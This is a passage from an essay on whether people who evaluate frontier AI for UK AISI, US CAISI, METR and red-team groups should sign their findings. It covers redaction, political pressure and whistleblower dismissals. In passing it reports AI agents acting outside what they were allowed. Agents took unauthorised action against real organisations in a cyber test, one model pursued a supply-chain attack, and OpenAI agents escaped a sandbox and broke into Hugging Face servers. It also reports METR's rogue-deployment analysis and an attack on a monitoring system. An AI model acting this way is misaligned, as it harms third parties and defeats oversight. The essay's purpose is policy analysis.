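### Reasons to leave names off

In Britain the simplest explanation is the convention that ministers answer to Parliament for their departments, while officials advise them and don't speak publicly for themselves. AISI is part of a government department, so its reports give the department's view. The convention explains American practice less well, because NIST scientists often sign technical work, as Raunak and Cihon did.

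Security is a stronger reason to withhold names in this field than in most. To judge what a test result means for public safety, UK AISI has to work out how somebody might cause harm, which often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. Staff who hold such information could become targets for foreign intelligence services. Leaving their names out of a report protects them only partially. In an experiment the institute described in April 2026, its staff placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment, and despite their precautions the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

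An unsigned report also still stands after the people who wrote it leave, which matters at an agency that had three heads in 2026. Teams do most evaluations, so the audit firms' objection to naming a single partner applies here too.

Leaving out individuals' names may help institutions be frank about their own failures. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an attack on the software supply chain, the software that other people's systems rely on. If the report had named the engineer who set up the test, that engineer would have had good reason to argue for a shorter report.

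### Reasons to sign

Evaluators mostly come from universities and AI companies, where a researcher's reputation depends on publications. An institute that keeps their names off its main work asks them to give up credit as well as pay. AISI partly makes up for this by letting them publish research papers under their own names. But those papers are the work furthest from decisions about a company's next release, so the discipline that comes from signing applies where the stakes are lower.

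Signed reports would also let readers see contributors' expertise and possible bias. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. His background is a reason both to take the centre's technical work seriously and to ask whether he took part in evaluating OpenAI's models. Readers of an unsigned report can't tell which judgments were his.

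An institution can bear much of the accountability instead of its individual staff. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI has built a track record this way without the public knowing which of its staff found what. The comparison is imperfect because the companies decide what to publish, and they may have left out findings that CAISI gave them.

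### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, which is part of the department. According to Transformer, the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In the department's milder account, described in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), it picked somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

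All these accounts agree that he left almost at once. None mentions a finding about any model, and he had hardly had time to make one. If the press reports are right, he lost the job because of his employment history. Unsigned evaluations could not have protected him, since journalists will always learn who runs an agency, but they might protect more junior staff, many of whom could have similar histories.

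A careful reader would want to know the same fact about his past, because someone who recently worked for Anthropic has a possible conflict of interest when testing its models. The usual remedy is for the official to stand aside from those tests. Removing the person altogether is much harsher, and it would disqualify many of the people who know how to do the work, because they learned it at the companies.

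Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no explanation when asked, so his departure is poor evidence of political pressure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The government did not name the officials.

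By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, relied on two former officials who asked for anonymity "to avoid repercussions for current staffers". They were protecting colleagues who had not spoken to the reporter. Signing a report would add little to the exposure of people whose former colleagues already worry about them this much, but it would also give an annoyed official a first target.

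Fear of this kind could affect evaluators even if the public never sees their names, because their managers know who wrote what, just as SAGE's chairs knew who had said what. When those managers are in the White House, a tester who wants to please them has to guess which conclusion they would like. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials may alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither side has pointed to an altered finding.

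### Reports that never appear

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). An executive order of 2 June had just told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of testing models' cyber abilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share these assessments with AI developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Ted Budd's office (2026). In the letter, Budd supported the security effort but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", pointing out that its public reports had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models.

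The centre still released some work, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of releases includes evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, all from after the June order. It also includes draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful or difficult things, which is open for comment until February 2027. All three evaluations are of Chinese models, whereas in the same months AISI published work on how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated supply-chain attacks, and on Mythos 5.

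Even if every American report is accurate, readers could still come away with a distorted picture, because they see official tests of foreign models and none of domestic ones. Signing the published reports would not fix this. Readers would learn who assessed GLM-5.3, but not whether the same person had also written a worrying assessment, now classified, of an American model. Candour here depends far more on which assessments are published than on who signs them.

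### A named chair and an advisory panel

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI for governments around the world. The UK commissioned it after hosting the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio has staked his reputation on the report in a way that nobody has on the GLM-5.2 assessment.

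He has an advisory panel whose members are nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the United Nations. As of July 2025, the membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page gives names and posts for 31 of them, with two countries still to nominate. It shows that the Japanese member was a senior executive at Sony, the Chinese member was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the American member was a Commerce Department lawyer, not one of CAISI's testers. Readers can also catch mistakes in the list, such as the South Korean member's job title, which is word for word the same as the Nigerian member's, presumably because somebody copied the wrong line.

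The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the rules on disagreement. The report should acknowledge where and why experts in the wider community disagree, and present the debate objectively. People working on the report should try to reach consensus, and if they can't, the report can note dissenting views but doesn't have to. The summary doesn't require dissenters to be named.

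The second edition came out in February 2026, with Bengio again in the chair and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. On employment, the writers report that some economists expect new jobs to replace those that AI removes, while others expect AI to reduce employment and wages substantially. They also report that expert opinion varies widely on the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and no one can regain it. They don't say how many of the report's contributors hold each view. Like the climate panel's writers, they describe positions in the research literature and leave out their own.

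Bengio's team can name its contributors with less risk than the institutes can. The team works mainly from published research, which it can read without any company's cooperation, whereas AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The report also doesn't judge individual products just before they launch. But governments chose the panel's members, so a member who dissents openly may have to explain it to a minister at home.

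### The EU's and the UN's scientific panels

The EU's panel of independent experts does work closer to that of the institutes. Article 68 of the AI Act set it up to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its members must be independent of AI developers, keep company information confidential and publicly declare their interests, so their names are public too. The Act gives dissenting members no right to publish a separate opinion, and leaves the panel's procedures to rules made by the Commission.

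The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a particular model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Article 90 requires the alert to give the panel's collective reasons, but not the members' individual views.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members by name early in 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. They mainly produce one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. Because 40 people share one summary, they will probably treat dissent much as the climate panel and Bengio's writers do, with phrases such as "some experts".

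Of these bodies, only the EU's panel both names its members publicly and issues formal warnings about a single company's model. If a majority of members vote for an alert and the company wants to fight it, the company's lawyers and lobbyists can find every member on the public record but can't see how each one voted. A member who opposed the alert may therefore face the same pressure as one who drafted it.

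## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: METR's reports

Outside groups other than governments also test AI companies' models. METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has evaluated models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. In 2026 some of its staff became embedded evaluators, meaning that a company gives them access similar to an employee's.

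Donations pay for most of this work. METR lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

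METR names 27 technical staff on its website but generally publishes its assessments under the organisation's name, so readers cannot tell which of those staff held a particular judgment.

### Checking a company's own argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with a report in which the company argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here meant the models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full and redacted versions of the report and an internal critique by another Anthropic team. METR also interviewed key Anthropic employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

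METR then graded 16 of Anthropic's claims. For nearly all of them, it gave separate marks for the reasoning, the information Anthropic supplied, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without spelling them out in the written reasoning Anthropic monitored. METR thought this unlikely and lowered its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion only slightly.

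An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues. The published version listed 12, some of them new, so METR had removed more than 11 of the original issues. It removed many because Anthropic had corrected its report, which is what a reviewer hopes for, but the public could not see how strong the first draft of Anthropic's argument had been.

METR handled this better in 2026. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it published separate reviews of the February and March versions. In May, METR (2026) did the same for a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research and development, and recommended that readers use the review of the original text.

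That review was also much harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests and the lack of any public sign of such automation supported that conclusion. Readers could learn from the review that the conclusion was probably right but poorly argued, which a single verdict of "agree" would not have told them.

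### Redaction and omission

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced trade secrets against the public interest reasonably, and whether any removed material affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. METR judged the redactions justified and found that only two groups of them mattered to its assessment: Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

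A company can also leave evidence out without any visible redaction. The February 2026 risk report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that the public never saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR had not examined whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A rule that covers only redactions therefore gives a company some reason to summarise sensitive material instead of publishing it with redactions.

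The August 2026 risk report shows how much a summary can lose. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

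METR had both documents, so it could compare what the company published with what the company had written privately. The public sentence was accurate as far as anyone knows, but less candid than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

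### Four companies and a silent exit

Between its reviews of Anthropic, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, with access to the model's raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

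METR asked whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

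In a footnote, METR described the limits of the exercise with unusual frankness:

- Any company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the loss highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
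- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.
- METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim when it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

METR said it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced both the silent exit and its high bar for contesting redactions.

If a company leaves without the public being told, the report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose that eight companies join such an exercise, two of them have a serious problem, and one of those two leaves. The public would read that one company in seven, or 14%, had a problem, when the real share was 25%. Readers of the May report could see four participants, but they could not learn from the list alone whether a fifth had left.

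The rule on unflattering claims is more defensible, since a careful evaluator should drop a claim that is both weak and beside the point. But METR mentions dropping only unflattering claims. If it kept flattering ones of the same quality, the report would lean towards reassurance. That would be conservatism in the sense used here if METR's staff privately thought worse of the companies than the report suggests. The footnote at least lets readers adjust for this. CAISI and UK AISI publish no comparable account of what they chose to leave out.

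METR published a summary of the report on Substack, where a commenter called the footnote perhaps the most important part and wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true of METR in early 2026, when nothing obliged the four companies to take part.

### What most of the staff judged

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

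Part of the answer came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

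METR's main conclusion went beyond the index and was unusually worded. Brinsa reports that most of the staff on the project thought it likely that Anthropic was making its models better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, AI accounted for 0.8 of the rise in pace from 1 to 2, so Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it.

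The word "most" shows that at least one person who saw the evidence did not join the judgment. Had METR written "METR finds", a reader might have assumed that everyone on the team agreed, or that the organisation had a settled view. "Most" also makes clear that the conclusion is an opinion formed from mixed evidence, not a direct measurement. METR could say this without identifying anyone, much as the Reserve Bank of Australia reports that three members dissented without naming them.

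"Most" is still a vague count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the embedded team at six. If the same six made the judgment, "most" would mean four or five. The other one or two might have thought the pace had barely changed, or had tripled, or that the evidence was too thin for any figure. A minister would want to know which, because these would be very different reasons to hesitate.

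The four or five also don't count as independent confirmations, because they worked from the same data, attended many of the same discussions, and presumably knew one another's views before they settled on the wording. Their agreement shows that the evidence persuaded most people who examined it closely, but a team from a different organisation might have read it differently.

Others soon dropped the distinction when they cited METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "estimated" the doubling. Bot Mutiny wrote that METR "concludes" it, and Anthropic later told a British parliamentary committee that METR "found" it. An unattributed count is easy to drop because nobody outside knows whom it describes or has reason to defend the minority.

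### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what was removed.

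Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This reason is more than commercial, since anyone who worries about the speed of AI progress should also worry about publishing information that could increase it. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the material.

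The redactions covered some of the most important questions. In a long commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly.

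METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Redacted evidence can be more informative than public evidence and still not support a firm conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than it would like.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but considered the omitted material too sensitive to give to the committee. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

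Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. This would let elected politicians check whether the redactions were reasonable. It would do less to test METR's reading of the data, because that takes specialists. White's letter also gave no date after which the material would stop being sensitive, whereas the Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years.

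### Colleagues who sign their own opinions

Individual METR staff publish judgments under their own names, and these don't always match the organisation's. An essay that Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, published on METR's site in July opens with a note that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. According to the note, Claude, Anthropic's model, had checked the mathematics, but no second human had.

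Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argued that if the code was as good as before and no wordier, every standard economic model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

Much depends on the assumptions. A commenter on the copy of Kwa's essay on the forum LessWrong worked out one case. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work used to take half of a researcher's day, then even instant coding would free only the other half, so useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise would mean that the proportions are flexible, that much of the new code is of little use, or that coding used to fill at least seven-eighths of the day. Colleagues could reasonably disagree about which is true, and Kwa wrote in a note that they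 did.

In November, Ajeya Cotra, another member of METR's technical staff, went further than her employer. METR had called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra, who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that from her reading of their report, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. The two statements concern different dates and may concern different thresholds, so they don't contradict each other, but Cotra's is plainer and readers can hold her to it.

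Mowshowitz also recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR lists among its technical staff, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's later estimate is right, that forecast was too low. Outsiders can judge Greenblatt's forecasting this way only because his name was on the forecast, so they can't do the same for the unnamed staff included in "most".

When experts are named, outsiders also have someone to question. When a reader on LessWrong asked about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist that OpenAI completed, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato repeated that the redactions had not affected the conclusions. Nobody has similarly explained the small discrepancy between CAISI's two published scores for GLM-5.2.

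### Promises about publication and the talks behind them

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes private talks in which both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cites two people familiar with the talks, who declined to be named because the matter was private.

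The companies feared that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret is often information that an evaluator needs to judge the risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

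Two days after that story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and said that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also set a standard for independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) told French readers that METR could publish freely, apart from limited exceptions for sensitive information. EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions, which is also a fair description.

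| METR document | Who decided which non-public evidence appeared | What METR told readers about removals |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic, which redacted its own report | Whether METR thought the redactions justified |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each of the four companies, for facts about itself | Only removals that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
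| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | That Anthropic had redacted evidence, and which conclusions depended on it |

The terms for the Frontier Risk Report also applied to OpenAI. None of the four companies could veto the public report, and each received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

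In November, METR published its key findings without editorial control, as Amodei had promised, but his promise did not cover the evidence for them. Controlling the evidence gives a company less power than controlling the conclusions, but it still lets the company decide how convincing the conclusions look.

### Ties that a ban on donations leaves in place

METR refuses company money to avoid the conflict of interest that auditors have because their clients pay them. Critics have also objected to METR's social ties with company staff, which no rule about money can remove. People who test advanced AI and people who build it come from the same small field, and many have worked together or may want to. METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments.

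Disclosing that some assessors have friends at a company is better than disclosing nothing, but readers can't do much with that information if the report doesn't show who made which judgment. If one person on a team of six has close friends at Anthropic, it matters whether that person was in the majority or the minority. Outsiders can use METR's staff list to look up past employers, but it doesn't show friendships or who worked on which report.

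Company employees are exposed too. METR's account of Anthropic relies partly on interviews, and people are likely to speak more carefully to an evaluator if their employer may object. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October reported such an objection from the company.

### Whose judgment readers are relying on

Readers can check an assessor's reasoning when the evidence is published, and need not care much who did it, but when the evidence is secret they have only the assessor's reliability to go on. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has doubled the pace of research at a company, and an assessor who has seen the secret data reports that it has. If such assessors are right 90% of the time, the reader should now put the chance at 79%. If they are right only 60% of the time, the reader should put it at 39%. Redaction therefore makes it far more important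 for the public to know who the assessors are and how often they have been right.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Better-known assessors would make opaque judgment easier to trust, but they would not help other researchers find mistakes in it.

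Assessors who need a company's cooperation also have more to lose by signing a harsh verdict. They depend on the company's goodwill to see its next model, and every other AI company, any of which might be a future employer, can see who signed. These risks are real, especially for junior staff, but leaving names off the report does little to protect assessors from the company under assessment. Anthropic gave the six METR employees their equipment and workspace, so it knows who they are. METR's footnote about held-back claims confirms that the pressure also affects institutional reports. METR as a whole needs the access, and its managers will feel that need whoever signs.

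The November assessment is only weak evidence that METR can resist such pressure. METR published an awkward finding and disclosed that most of the best evidence was missing, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. But Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down because progress was so fast, and Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. A harder test will come when the company disputes a METR conclusion that rests on secret evidence.

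For now, METR's staff sign the judgments that readers can most easily check. Kwa worked from a figure that Anthropic had made public, and Cotra from a published report. The judgment based on evidence the public can't see has no individual's name on it.

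## Red-teamers and laboratory staff who report risks

Red-teamers' findings are usually much easier to check than METR's judgment about the pace of research at Anthropic. A red-team finding is a claim that a certain kind of request makes a certain version of a model do something its developer forbids. The developer can test this by sending the same request, so it can act on a report from a stranger. Nobody can test an overall judgment of risk like METR's this way, so it matters more who made it.

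Repeating an attack is an imperfect check because a model's answers vary. If an attack works one time in ten, a developer who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it work. Someone also has to judge how serious the result is, and it takes a biologist to say whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker. Members of the public can rarely repeat the attack, because responsible publishers leave out the method.

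Names matter most when red-teamers find nothing, because a failed search shows only that these people didn't find a weakness in the time they had. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whoever found it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness, and that skilled testers would find it 80% of the time and beginners 20% of the time. If the testers find nothing, a reader should put the chance of a weakness at 17% if they were skilled and 44% if they were beginners.

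### Thanked by name, credited by employer

Companies describe some of these tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, in 2023, thanked its outside testers by name and added that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's release plans. Its card for o1, in December 2024, listed individual red-teamers alphabetically and organisations separately. It described the work of the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR under their names, but readers couldn't match individuals to findings. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, also named Apollo as an organisation when it reported the group's advice against releasing an early version of the model. The 2026 documents that credit the UK's AISI with finding weaknesses continue this practice of attributing findings to organisations.

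METR also identifies the testers only by employer in its summary of a red-teaming exercise at OpenAI in late 2026. "A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee" spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. METR did name its investigators of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists the three people who worked on OpenAI's premises for six days: METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher on contract to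 METR.

A shared list of acknowledgments is a weak reward because the person who found the worst flaw gets the same mention as the person who found none. It therefore adds little to the discipline effect, although the company knows who did well and can invite them back. Confidentiality also makes it harder for testers to claim credit themselves. When OpenAI set up a network of outside red-teamers in 2023, it warned applicants that projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely.

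Developers also usually grant organisations non-public access under one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper has 48 named authors, but only Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, endorses all of it. As with GPT-4's testers, readers can see who else contributed but not what each of them believes.

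### Protection for people who find flaws

Researchers who test a model without an invitation may break the company's terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise two safe harbours, or protections for people who follow agreed rules. One would rule out legal action against good-faith research, and the other would stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts for it. Universities or other trusted bodies could decide who qualified, so a company couldn't admit only friendly critics.

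In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, based on practice in software security. Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately, give it time to make a fix, and then publish with credit. The proposal included a standard report form, company programmes to receive the reports, and a coordinating centre to pass each one to every affected developer, since an attack on one model often works on others. Reporters could remain anonymous, which makes little difference to the recipient because it can test a claim without knowing who sent it.

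Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who comply with established best practices, so that nobody could use a safe harbour to escape responsibility for real harm. This is sensible, but whoever grants the protection would have to know who the researchers are to check whether they complied. The researchers could still stay anonymous to the public, and perhaps to the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators alongside protection for whistleblowers, since both could reveal more than developers choose to disclose.

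### The "right to warn" letter

Employees often warn about things that outsiders can't test, such as a rushed safety check. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. TechYes' *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The six included all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI. Five former OpenAI employees used their names.

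The letter reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* made four demands, some of which companies and governments have since partly met. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories had asked for a stronger process, one that reached regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise, and whose anonymity employees could verify without having to trust their employer.

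| What the letter asked of companies | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned pay for making it | OpenAI had already dropped such terms for most departing staff in May 2024. California now bans contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting grave dangers to the authorities |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The EU has a tool for reporting to its regulator. Neither requires a route to an independent expert body |
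| Freedom to criticise openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected | No general legal right. Practice inside OpenAI is in dispute |
| No retaliation against people who go public with confidential information after other routes fail | The EU protects this in limited circumstances. California's frontier AI law does not |

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for calling the company reckless but offering few details. The signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Readers could still judge the case for better reporting channels without knowing who the six anonymous signatories were, because it didn't rest on any secret fact. They would have had much more reason to ask for names if the letter had alleged a particular safety failure.

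OpenAI employees already had an example of what could happen to someone who signed a warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, had shared a memo with OpenAI's board about weak security. According to his account in *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 post on the letter, he received a formal warning for this and was later fired. The main official reason was that he had leaked information in a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, but he was told that he was fired rather than warned again because of the memo. Mowshowitz had seen no denial of his account.

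### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. It first said they had mishandled sensitive information by going outside company procedures. On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not publish details or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

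Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a signed letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he was doing the work.

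Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and says she reported the mistake to the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's written reasoning closely enough to spot bad intentions. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

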